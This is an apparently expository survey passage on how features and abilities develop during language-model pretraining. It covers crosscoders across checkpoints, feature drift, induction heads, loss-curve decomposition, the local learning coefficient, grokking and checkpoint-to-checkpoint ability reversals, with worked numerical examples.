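In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured each feature's effect on a grammatical task to find out when features become useful. They studied three decoder-only models with about 1 billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They chose four checkpoints per model based on how accuracy on subject–verb agreement changed during training and how similar the middle-layer activations were between checkpoints. Pythia's accuracy rose from close to 50% at 128 million training tokens to more than 90% at 4 billion, with a smaller turning point at 1 billion, so they used those three checkpoints and one at 286 billion.

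This selection saves a lot of computing. Training a crosscoder with 16,384 features on three checkpoints and 400 million tokens of text took about 12 hours on one graphics processor. But the selection leaves a gap between 4 and 286 billion tokens, which covers 94% of Pythia's training. A feature that appears only at the last checkpoint could have formed at almost any time in that gap.

The effect of a feature is the damage done by setting its strength to zero. After "The octopi", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Suppose it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and both become 0.4 without the feature. The indirect effect is the change in the log-probability difference:

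ln(0.4 / 0.4) − ln(0.2 / 0.6) ≈ 1.10

Repeating this for every feature would take thousands of runs, so Bayazit and colleagues estimated all the effects together from gradients. They then calculated each feature's relative indirect effect at a checkpoint by dividing the size of its effect there by the sum of its effect sizes at all checkpoints. If the effect is 0.10 at an early checkpoint and 1.10 at a late one, the late checkpoint's relative indirect effect is 1.10 / 1.20, or 0.92. A feature with this relative indirect effect could have a relative decoder norm of 0.8 or 0.5.

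The shares below come from their crosscoder for three Pythia checkpoints.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
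| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, the model relied on features that detected particular word pieces and irregular nouns. Many of these faded, and features for whole grammatical categories took over. The most important features were mostly the same at 4 and 286 billion tokens, but many others mattered at only one of these checkpoints, even though accuracy barely changed between them. A few features mattered at 1 and 286 billion tokens but hardly at all at 4 billion. These were generally harder to interpret and often responded to random tokens, punctuation or line breaks.

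BLOOM's features became more multilingual during training. At 6 billion tokens, the model had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English, and the features it used across languages mostly detected punctuation. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its starting level by 341 billion, though accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. Hindi shared few features with the other languages beyond those for punctuation and brackets.

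They describe this as language-specific features merging into shared ones, but a crosscoder can't show merging directly. It gives each feature a single activation strength per token, shared across all checkpoints, so the same feature can't respond only to English early in training and to both English and French later. The crosscoder can only show an English feature fading while a bilingual one grows. It can't show whether the model built the second from the first.

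When Bayazit and colleagues removed features one at a time from Pythia, the relative indirect effect correlated better with the actual damage at different checkpoints than the relative norm did (rank correlations of 0.945 and 0.787). This gap is weaker evidence for the method than it seems, because the relative indirect effect estimates exactly this kind of damage on the same task, while the relative norm ignores the task. Still, the result confirms that the gradient estimates are good. In OLMo, between 4 and 33 billion tokens, the relative norm did slightly better.

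The dictionary also fits some checkpoints better than others. Replacing Pythia's activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. Reconstruction errors can't raise an early model's loss as much because its predictions are already poor, but an increase of 0.54 means that the finished model uses a lot of information that the features don't capture.

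### Before and after step 1,000

To track features at finer time intervals, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained crosscoders on 32 Pythia checkpoints at once, from the same training steps that He and colleagues later used. It examined one middle layer of the 160-million-parameter model, using up to 98,304 features, and one middle layer of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, using 32,768.

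Most features followed one of two courses. Some existed in the random initial network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then slowly decayed. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at various times afterwards. Once formed, most features lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints, close to the maximum of 66% (21 of 32) for a feature that appears at step 1,000.

The features' directions changed at the same time. A typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was almost at right angles to its direction afterwards, and from then on it rotated slowly. This timing fits the results of Bayazit and colleagues, who found that the shift from word pieces to grammatical categories in Pythia began between the checkpoints at 1 and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500 and 2,000.

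Ge and colleagues also found that more complex features tend to peak later. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 random features from 1 to 5, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation. The better evidence comes from features they identified by fixed rules in the larger model. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that depend on the wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did induction features, which are active when a token recurs and help predict the token that followed it before.

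The small model used different features as training went on to process sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". It first used plural-noun features, then features that mark the intervening phrase or its end. Three of these later features each had the largest effect at different points in training. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance on the task, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to recover it. Accuracy alone would not have shown that the model kept changing how it solved the task.

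The loss falls before step 1,000, when most features don't exist yet. Ge and colleagues compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions matched both closely early in training, and by then the loss was near the lowest value that these frequencies alone allow. They call this period the statistical learning phase and the later one the feature learning phase. The early match is consistent with the resemblance to n-gram models that Chang and co-authors found.

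They add a geometric measure of how much room each feature has:

room for feature i = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here uᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1. Two features of length 1 at right angles each get a value of 1, for a total of 2. If they point the same way, each gets ½, for a total of 1. In both models, the total first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues think the initial features become compressed to make room for new ones.

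The crosscoder probably exaggerates the contrast between the phases. Of its 32 checkpoints, 21 come from step 1,000 or later, and the loss adds up errors over all of them, so learning a feature that is useful only before step 1,000 reduces the loss very little. Bayazit and colleagues, who used fewer checkpoints, did find features that helped with agreement at around step 500. Training a crosscoder on only the first 11 checkpoints would show how many early features the full one misses. The token-frequency results are the best support for an early statistical phase, because they don't depend on the crosscoder.

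### Directions that keep moving

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a sparse autoencoder on one checkpoint and used its weights to initialize the autoencoder for the next. Activations usually change little between neighbouring checkpoints, so each later autoencoder needed less than a twentieth of the usual training. Many features also kept the same index, which allows them to be matched across checkpoints. This method needs activations from only one checkpoint at a time, whereas a crosscoder needs them from every checkpoint for each token, which multiplies the storage required. The method can also run while the language model is still training.

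In Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, features for particular tokens, such as "century", existed before training began, at step 0, which is consistent with probes succeeding on untrained networks. Features for concepts appeared later. One for user authentication responds to both the word "authentication" and the code "getRole()". Some numbered features kept their meaning, some changed it, and some started as noise and became coherent.

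To measure how far a feature has formed, Xu and colleagues took the 25 token occurrences on which it is most active at the end of training. At each earlier checkpoint, they computed the average cosine similarity among the activations for those occurrences and subtracted the average for random tokens. If the two averages are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.4. Most features' scores rose gradually. Ge and colleagues measured when decoder norms rose and found both gradual and abrupt rises. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) reports clear thresholds in training time and model size.

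These results needn't conflict, because an average over 25 contexts can rise smoothly even if the individual contexts join the group suddenly. The measure is also biased towards the end of training, since it selects the occurrences that belong together at that point.

Xu and colleagues compared each feature's decoder vector with its final version and found, more surprisingly, that most moved a long way during training. Many features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, and the directions became stable only late. A feature can respond to the same words throughout while its direction rotates by 60 degrees (a cosine of 0.5 between the old and new directions), if the later layers adjust. This drift helps explain why a probe trained at one checkpoint can fail at another.

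Some of the movement could come from the autoencoder, which is trained further at every checkpoint. Xu and colleagues compared their autoencoders with conventionally trained ones and found that they behaved similarly. A more direct control would be to continue training an autoencoder for the same number of steps on an unchanged checkpoint and measure how far its directions drift.

### Following the output vectors

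He et al. fitted a crosscoder to weights instead of activations. Each row of the output matrix corresponds to the same token, such as "keys", at every checkpoint, and the dictionary covers the whole vocabulary, including rare words. Each feature stands for a group of tokens and a direction along which their rows move together.

Their version also relaxes the rule that a feature is active at either all checkpoints or none. All checkpoints still share the same strength, but a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its strength times its decoder norm there exceeds a threshold. With the earlier norms of 0.2 and 0.8, a strength of 2 and a threshold of 1, the products are 0.4 and 1.6, so the feature is off early and on late for that token.

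The dictionaries explained 81% to 92% of the variance in the output vectors of three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, using only 1% to 2% of their features per row. For Pythia-160M, they reconstructed checkpoints that He and colleagues had left out of the fitting nearly as well as the ones used in it, which suggests that the trajectories between the chosen checkpoints are reasonably smooth.

To date the reorganisation, they took the geometric mean of six kinds of change between neighbouring checkpoints, including how much the norms changed and how far the directions turned. This mean is high only if all six are fairly high. They compared it with the means they got after shifting the six curves in time relative to each other. This gave the early dates mentioned earlier, close to step 1,000 in Pythia.

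He and colleagues also trained probes on the rows, without the dictionary, to recognise 35 broad categories, such as nouns for animals, from the lexical database WordNet. These categories became readable during the same early window, and the tests included controls for word frequency, length and other surface properties. So in Pythia, features in a middle layer and the vectors for output words both reorganised around step 1,000. The method can't follow intermediate features that never align with particular output words, so it complements activation crosscoders but can't replace them.

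### Penalties that make old features look new

The L1 penalty can make a feature that exists at both checkpoints look specific to one of them. Suppose a feature's true contribution to a token's activation has length a and doesn't overlap with any other feature. At each checkpoint, the crosscoder picks the length d that minimises

(a − d)² + λd.

For a true length a, the fitted length is d = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, true lengths of 0.2 and 0.8 give fitted lengths of 0 and 0.6. The relative decoder norm rises from 0.8 to 1, so a feature that was weak early in training looks entirely new.

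*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Ye et al., 2026) and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) both cite earlier work by Minder and co-authors on this problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* also mentions decoupling, in which separate features come to represent one shared property. Both papers use BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of the strongest features per token instead of penalizing features for their size.

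Bayazit and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which shrinks features and can suppress weak ones entirely. Their relative indirect effect doesn't correct for this, because a feature with a decoder norm of zero at some checkpoint also has an effect of zero there. Some features that seem to appear only at the end of training may therefore have existed earlier in a weaker form. Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so strong features should shrink much less, though it can still suppress weak ones.

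### Massive activations

Dropping the L1 penalty can make another problem worse. In many language models, a few activation values on certain tokens are enormous. Delisle and Tan found that, as a result, a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers they studied. A dictionary can represent that direction in many ways. For example, one feature along (1, 0) with strength 10 gives exactly the vector (10, 0), and so do two features along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) with strength 6.25 each, because their second coordinates cancel.

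A different seed can produce a different pair of features. Removing either feature leaves (5, −3.75) or (5, 3.75), which halves the intended signal and adds a spurious one, so the removed feature appears very important. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

Ge and colleagues used Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, two of the affected models. Between 9% and 26% of the top 50 features recurred in another run with BatchTopK and two similar selection rules, compared with about 97% with an L1 penalty. The penalty helps because it makes the loss 12.5 for the two-feature solution above and only 10 for the single feature.

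These experiments used ordinary autoencoders on finished models, so the figures may not carry over to crosscoders, but they are reason enough to train a second crosscoder with a different seed before describing how any particular feature develops. Bayazit and colleagues used three seeds, and the crosscoders reconstructed the activations about equally well, but they could do so without having learned the same features.

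Delisle and Tan prefer to fix this by removing the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and adding it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty to the existing rule also raised the share, from 6.4% to 94.9% in GPT-2. Removing the direction is better for comparing checkpoints, because an L1 penalty would bring back the shrinkage. It would be sensible to compute the direction separately at each checkpoint, because it may not exist early in training. If it appears between two checkpoints, a crosscoder could learn "new" features that only reconstruct it.

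Reconstruction scores also need to be corrected for the dominant direction. An autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Even after this problem was fixed, only 44% to 68% of all features recurred between seeds. Conclusions about general trends, such as the decline of word-piece detectors, are therefore safer than conclusions about how a single feature changes during training.

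### Changes in use and small changes

Because all checkpoints contribute to one list of feature strengths, the list can't show which of them made a feature active. Yu and colleagues faced this problem when they studied distillation, a form of post-training in which a small model learns from the predictions of a larger one. They trained crosscoders on the small model before and after distillation, together with the larger model. To read one version of the small model, they put its activation into the inputs for both versions and kept the larger model's input fixed. With only two checkpoints and no larger model, this would amount to

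f = ReLU((E₁ + E₂)x + b).

Using E₁ alone would not work when the two versions are very similar. The crosscoder then receives nearly the same vector twice, so training determines the sum of E₁ and E₂ but leaves their difference close to its random starting value.

Using this readout, Yu and colleagues found that distillation created no new features. More than 98% of the frequently used features changed in firing frequency by no more than 20%, and those that changed most were related to words such as "Wait" and "So". Decoder norms barely changed, so an analysis of norms alone would have missed these shifts. In pretraining, the method is likely to work best for neighbouring checkpoints. A crosscoder for steps 0 and 143,000 is trained only on pairs of very different vectors, so giving it the same vector twice would be very unlike anything in its training data.

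Crosscoders can also miss small changes completely. A common feature that appears in both models reduces the reconstruction error much more than a rare one that has changed slightly, so the dictionary tends to spend its capacity on the common one. Kassem and colleagues added a term for the difference between the two activations:

‖(x₂ − x₁) − (D₂ − D₁)f‖²

They also reserved 80% of the features for explaining this difference. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including one trained to conceal a particular word, the method found features that changed the trained behaviour when strengthened or weakened. It performed as well as a simpler method that needs no dictionary, so the dictionary has not yet proved necessary. Nobody in these studies tried the method on pretraining checkpoints. It might help there late in a run, when neighbouring checkpoints differ little.

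### Three sites in an encoder-decoder model

All the pretraining results above come from decoder-only models, so features in a translation model may not form in the same order or at similar times. Testing this would take separate crosscoders at the three places suited to probes: the encoder output, the cross-attention output and the decoder state. One crosscoder can't cover all three, because source tokens and target positions don't match one to one. As before, every checkpoint needs the same reference prefixes.

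Three sites are necessary because a feature can seem to grow at one of them without changing at another. Suppose an encoder feature for past tense has a strength of 5 on "was" in "The man was sleeping", at both an early and a late checkpoint. The decoder's attention to "was" increases from 0.1 to 0.9 as training proceeds. Ignoring the matrix that each head applies first, the feature contributes

0.1 × 5 = 0.5 early and 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 late

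to the cross-attention output. A crosscoder at that site would put 90% of the feature's norm at the late checkpoint, while the encoder's crosscoder would divide it equally. Comparing the two would show that the decoder had learned where to attend and that the encoder had represented tense all along.

If Snell and colleagues are right that attention concentrates only after source vectors differ in usefulness, features should generally appear in the encoder before they grow in the cross-attention output. To test whether the decoder uses the tense feature, a researcher could remove it from the vector for "was" and measure how far the preference for "dormait" over "dort" falls after the prefix "L'homme". The decoder may still get the tense from "sleeping" if the encoder has spread it there, so the experiment should also remove the feature from all source positions at once.

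## Detecting abrupt changes in abilities and attention heads

Training a crosscoder for every layer of every run would take a lot of compute, so researchers looking for abrupt changes usually start with measurements that take less. The loss takes the least because every training run already records it, but it is averaged over many tokens, which can hide a sudden change.

Suppose a model learns to close its brackets, and this affects one token in 1,000. If the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 1 within a few steps, the average falls by

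4 / 1,000 = 0.004 nats,

which is too little to see among the ordinary differences between batches. A thousand such improvements at different times could add up to a smooth decline of 4 nats. Barez and colleagues describe a theory of this kind, the quantisation model. It proposes that models learn separate units of ability, each perhaps abruptly, and that the total declines smoothly because some units matter for many more tokens than others. A smooth loss curve fits this theory, but it fits gradual learning equally well.

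### Induction heads and a bump in the loss

The loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, so a stretch where it falls faster again suggests that something changed for many tokens at once. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 decoder-only Transformers through training. They found one such stretch early in the training of models with more than one layer.

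To find out what had changed, they separately measured in-context learning, which they define as using the earlier text in a passage to predict a token better. Their score is the loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many passages. For example, if the loss is 2.6 nats at the 500th token and 3.0 at the 50th, the score is −0.4. The extra context then lowers the loss by 0.4 nats, which makes the correct token about 1.5 times as probable. Subtracting the losses removes much of what affects both positions, such as general knowledge of grammar.

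The extra context reduced loss by less than 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens. The reduction reached roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and hardly changed after that, in both small and large models. Induction heads formed during the same period.

An induction head continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a story contains the name "Dursleys", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys", and "urs" has just appeared a second time. A head in an earlier layer has already added to each token information about the token before it, so the first "leys" contains information about "urs". The induction head uses this information to attend to "leys" and raise its score as the next token. This takes two layers, and the one-layer model never formed induction heads or gained much from long contexts.

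The losses on individual tokens also changed as copying would predict, which makes it less likely that the two events fell in the same window by coincidence. In the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the loss on a repeated "leys" fell sharply. The loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. The bump also didn't coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate. In another experiment, a change in architecture that made induction heads easier to form also made the improvement happen earlier.

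The evidence is weaker for large models, for which Olsson and colleagues had only 15 points in training. They also point out that both events could have a common cause. For example, the model may have learned to combine heads from different layers at that moment, which would help with much more than copying. A constant score doesn't mean the mechanism stays the same, since the loss at the 50th token keeps falling and the loss at the 500th must fall by the same amount to keep the score constant. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) objects that most studies of these heads use tasks where the answer is already in the context. Induction heads alone can't explain how a model learns a task when there is nothing to copy.

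Whether the change counts as abrupt also depends on the time scale. The window covers only 1% to 2% of a large model's training, but it lasts for 2.5 billion tokens, as long as all the training before it. The change would look much less sudden on a plot with a logarithmic time axis.

### Learning curves for a million tokens

Olsson and colleagues knew which ability to measure, whereas Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, recorded the loss on one million individual tokens of unseen text. They trained five decoder-only models with 124 million parameters each and saved 222 checkpoints per run. The text the models generated progressed from single common words to short phrases, as in the n-gram comparison from the same study. After 100 steps, 99.8% of the tokens they produced were "the", a comma or a full stop, and after 1,000 steps,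 86.5% of their completions contained "of the first".

Chang and colleagues measured each token's loss in bits. Guessing evenly among 50,000 vocabulary items gives a chance-level loss of 15.6 bits. They smoothed each loss curve and counted a token as acquired when the curve first passed the halfway point between chance and its minimum. A token whose minimum loss is 3.6 bits is therefore acquired when its loss first falls to 9.6 bits. They measured forgetting by adding up every later rise in the smoothed curve. If the loss falls to 4 bits, climbs to 7 and falls again to 2, the forgetting score is 3.

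Frequent tokens were learned earlier and forgotten less. Many tokens' curves had sudden drops or rises that recurred across runs. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. Each run shuffled the data differently, so no single batch can explain why the same token suddenly improved at about the same time in all of them. But the runs shared their architecture, corpus and training settings, so the timing might differ in another model.

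A sudden increase in one token's loss can also be a sign of learning. "Mrs Potter" became harder to predict because the model had learned a rule that usually works. A detector that flags only drops in loss would miss this change.

### Splitting the loss on a single token

A token's curve can still hide changes if the token depends on several abilities. To predict a digit in a sum, a model must add two digits and sometimes carry a one. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, separate such contributions with a method called POLCA. It divides each change in a token's loss among different directions of movement in the space of all the model's weights:

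change in loss ≈ Σ (b · g)(b · Δθ)

g is the gradient of the token's loss, Δθ is the change in the weights between two checkpoints, and the sum runs over a set of perpendicular directions b. Suppose there are two weights, with g = (−3, 2) and Δθ = (0.1, 0.1). Movement along the first axis changes the loss by −0.3, and movement along the second changes it by +0.2. The token's loss curve shows only the total, −0.1.

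Kangaslahti and colleagues use the directions in which the loss has the highest curvature at various points in training, and their full method corrects for that curvature. For each direction, they add up the changes in a token's loss over time, then group tokens with similar curves.

They tested POLCA on a decoder-only model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves recovered the position of the digit, but the best group for carrying contained only 51% carries, compared with 97% using POLCA. The comparison somewhat favours POLCA, because it produces separate groups for every direction and so has more chances to find a good one. But one of the first two directions already gave a group with 90% carries, so the extra chances can't explain the result.

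Kangaslahti and colleagues also report that 35.5% of POLCA's groups had a "hidden breakthrough", compared with none for the ordinary loss. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most and count it as hidden if the average date falls after the total loss has flattened. Because even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, the figure is evidence that many groups changed late, but not that they changed abruptly.

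In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions kept had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained "to" and "from" after a sentence's first clause. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them fell when the loss on similar phrases in lists rose, and vice versa. This model and the arithmetic model both had only three layers. Finding the directions takes a lot of computation, and the method needs closely spaced checkpoints (every 20 steps in the arithmetic model), which the public suites don't provide.

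### Dividing a run into states

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, looked for phases of training in the weights. They computed 14 statistics at each checkpoint, such as the size and variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. In such a model, a run is always in one of a few hidden states, each with its own typical statistics, and moves between states with fixed probabilities. Fitting one model to 40 runs with different seeds shows the sequence of states each run went through.

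Hu and colleagues' main example was a one-layer Transformer that learned to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The fastest runs went directly from the initial state to the final one, while slower runs passed through one or two others. On the fast route, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations. On the slower routes, it first fell by either 0.59 or 2.08 standard deviations. Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs skip it and the runs that stay in it longer learn more slowly.

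The method divides any training run into states, so a boundary between states isn't evidence of an abrupt change. It found states even in an image classifier that learned smoothly, and all 40 runs passed through the same states in the same order. The method is more useful for finding where runs diverge.

### The local learning coefficient

Another detector measures how many ways there are to change the weights slightly without raising the loss. If θ* is a set of weights at a local minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, so does the volume:

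V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant. (In some cases the exact formula also has a logarithmic factor.)

For a model with one weight w and a loss of w², the loss stays within ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of that range is 2ε^(1/2), so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. Making ε 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range by a factor of 100 but the second by only 10. A lower λ means a flatter minimum, where more of the neighbouring weights work almost as well. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ, so λ serves as a measure of the complexity the model actually uses.

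Researchers estimate λ in a real network by sampling weights near a checkpoint. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracked λ in models trained on text and on small regression problems. The trajectory of λ divided training into stages that matched changes in the models' structure and behaviour. The paper calls this preliminary evidence of a link between λ and these changes.

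Barez and colleagues describe a version of the method for single attention heads, which Wang and co-authors applied to a two-layer model in 2025. Heads of the same type had similar trajectories, and the method revealed a previously unknown group of heads that had memorised common token sequences, including ones with gaps. An induction score could not have found them, since it detects only induction heads. The method's drawbacks are that the estimates take a lot of computation and assume the model is at a local minimum, which a checkpoint from the middle of training usually hasn't reached.

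### When the metric creates the jump

A sharp rise in an ability score can come from how researchers measure the ability. According to Barez and colleagues, Schaeffer and co-authors raised this objection in 2023 about abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly in larger models. It applies equally to abilities that seem to emerge suddenly between training checkpoints.

Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and counts as solved only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its exact-match score is p¹⁰. In the table, p rises in equal steps.

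| Probability for each token | Exact match on ten tokens | Loss on the whole answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 4.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Exact match barely changes for the first two steps and then rises from 0.11 to 0.60, although the model improved by the same amount at each step. The loss on the same answers falls steadily. The jump matters to someone who needs a complete answer, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened inside the model.

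This explains some of the reported cases but not all, because researchers have also observed abrupt changes in continuous measures. The in-context score, for example, is a difference between two losses and has no pass threshold. Chang and colleagues' loss curves also show sudden changes on individual tokens. Researchers who report an abrupt change in accuracy should therefore also plot the probability or loss of the correct answer at the same checkpoints. If that curve is smooth, the metric probably produced the jump.

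### Abrupt totals from gradual parts

Even a continuous measure can change sharply without any one component changing sharply. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied this in a two-layer attention-only Transformer. Each input showed two images with random labels, then a third image from one of the two classes, and the model had to copy the right label. It first reached 50% accuracy by guessing between the two labels. After a long plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to almost 100%.

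Several induction heads formed, and their contributions added up. The strongest head alone achieved 98% accuracy, as did the other heads together without it. Barez and colleagues attribute the sharp transition to the combined effect of such heads, each of which develops gradually. This can happen if the outcome has a threshold. For example, suppose the model chooses the right label only when that label's score exceeds 1, and three heads each add an amount that grows slowly from 0 to 0.5. The answer changes when each head's contribution passes ⅓, even though no head changes abruptly.

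Without a threshold, a sum can't rise more abruptly than its most abrupt part, but a product can. Singh and colleagues' explanation of the jump relies on a product. An induction head needs information about the previous token, a way to match it and a way to copy the label. If each works at 0.2 of its full strength, the product is 0.008, and at 0.8 it is 0.51. Exact match uses the same arithmetic, but here the multiplication takes place inside the network.

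It also explains the plateau. In a simplified version of their toy model, three numbers a, b and c have to multiply to 1, and the loss is

½(1 − abc)².

Gradient descent raises a at a rate of (1 − abc)bc. If a, b and c are all 0.1, the rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, the rate is 0.9, about 90 times as high. Each part learns slowly until the others work, and then they speed each other up. When the researchers supplied finished versions of the other parts during training, the remaining part learned smoothly.

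Cross-attention also multiplies two learned parts, the attention weights and the source vectors, so a translation model might begin to use its source suddenly. Comparing the model's loss given the correct source sentence with its loss given a wrong one at every checkpoint would test this with a continuous measure, similar to the in-context score for longer contexts.

### Grokking and progress measures

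During a plateau, a mechanism may be forming without visibly affecting behaviour. A progress measure is a continuous quantity, computed from the model's internals, that tracks this formation. To design one, researchers usually work out how the finished mechanism operates and then measure its parts at earlier checkpoints.

The best-understood example comes from grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but fails on new ones until much later. Barez and colleagues describe how Nanda and co-authors analysed this in 2023 in networks trained on modular addition, the same task that Hu and colleagues used. With a modulus of 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7. The trained network solved such problems with trigonometry. It can treat each number as an angle on a circle with 113 positions, so that adding numbers means adding angles, and a sum past 113 wraps around by itself. The identity

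cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

gives the combined angle from the two separate ones.

Measures based on this mechanism showed it growing gradually throughout the plateau, while the network still relied on memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped once the mechanism was complete and the memorising parts disappeared. Varma and co-authors (2023) attribute the switch to weight decay, which penalises large weights and so favours whichever mechanism needs smaller weights for the same output.

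Grokking is a poor model of pretraining in several ways. Networks in grokking studies pass over a small dataset many times, often with strong weight decay, while a large language model may process most of its text only once. Barez and colleagues warn that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over. The delay before generalisation also depends on details of the set-up, and Hu and colleagues greatly reduced it with a few changes that stabilise training, such as adding normalisation layers. A translation system that trains for many epochs on a small corpus is somewhat closer to the grokking setting, but that alone doesn't make grokking likely.

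Two results from language models are more relevant, and Barez and colleagues cover both. Chen and co-authors found that attention heads in an encoder-only model trained to fill in masked words began to follow grammatical structure during a sharp drop in the loss. The model improved on a grammar benchmark only afterwards. Zucchet and co-authors studied how models learn facts and found a plateau during which performance hardly improved while attention circuits for recalling facts formed. Rapid improvement followed. The model would have appeared to stop learning during the plateau to anyone who tested only its factual knowledge.

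### Abilities that disappear and return

The changes described so far went in one direction, but Wen and colleagues found many that reversed in OLMo 3 and Apertus, both decoder-only models. The arithmetic test on which OLMo 3 briefly fell from 81% to 0% was one of six they used. In each test, a shallow answer conflicts with one that requires working out the task. In one, the examples in the prompt may label positive reviews "negative" and negative ones "positive", to see whether the model follows the new rule or keeps using the usual labels. Another uses variants of the puzzle about a bat and a ball that together cost $1.10, where the tempting answer is wrong.

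Wen and colleagues call the switching mode-hopping, and they tested several simpler explanations for it. They compared the probabilities of the two answers as well as accuracy, which addresses much of the objection about metrics. Training a checkpoint for one more step barely changed its answers, so they were not so close to switching that any update would change them. Averaging the weights of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

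Their explanation is that general and shallow circuits compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which ones prevail. In a small experiment, they continued training one checkpoint on text chosen to favour either the shallow pattern or the general solution. The model's behaviour stabilised in the intended direction, which supports the role of the data. The evidence for distinct circuits is weaker because the tests measure only outputs. If two mechanisms are both present and the right answer's advantage in log-odds falls from 1.4 to −1.4, its probability falls from 0.80 to 0.20. Since every prompt in a test contains the same trap, accuracy could then drop to zero even though both mechanisms remain.

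A low score at a single checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks an ability. Similarly, if a researcher disables an attention head at a checkpoint where the shallow mechanism dominates, the head may seem irrelevant to a task it supports a few checkpoints later.

A single test also can't show that a checkpoint generalises well overall. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews with swapped labels had a correlation of only 0.43, and scores on sentiment and topic tasks were almost unrelated. Wen and colleagues still found some checkpoints that scored consistently well or badly. They trained two of these further on mathematics, and the one from 4.5 trillion tokens then did much better on science questions than the one from 4.9 trillion. It also outperformed the final pretraining checkpoint, so the final checkpoint isn't always the best one for studying what a model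 can do.

### Predicting a change before it happens

If a mechanism forms before the ability it supports, measuring the mechanism could give researchers early warning of the ability. Barez and colleagues conclude that nearly all the evidence for this is retrospective. Researchers already knew the ability had appeared when they took the finished mechanism apart and traced it back through saved checkpoints. The results for the local learning coefficient have the same limitation, and Hu and colleagues state that their model relates states to learning speed but doesn't forecast it.

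Warning signs identified in hindsight seem more reliable than they are, because researchers start from cases where the ability appeared and don't count the times when a similar structure formed and nothing followed. Searching many possible signals also makes a warning sign seem more reliable than it is. Wen and colleagues tried to predict how well a checkpoint would generalise from measures of its activations and gradients, choosing the best layer for each measure. Many of the correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, but random numbers reached 0.40 under the same procedure.

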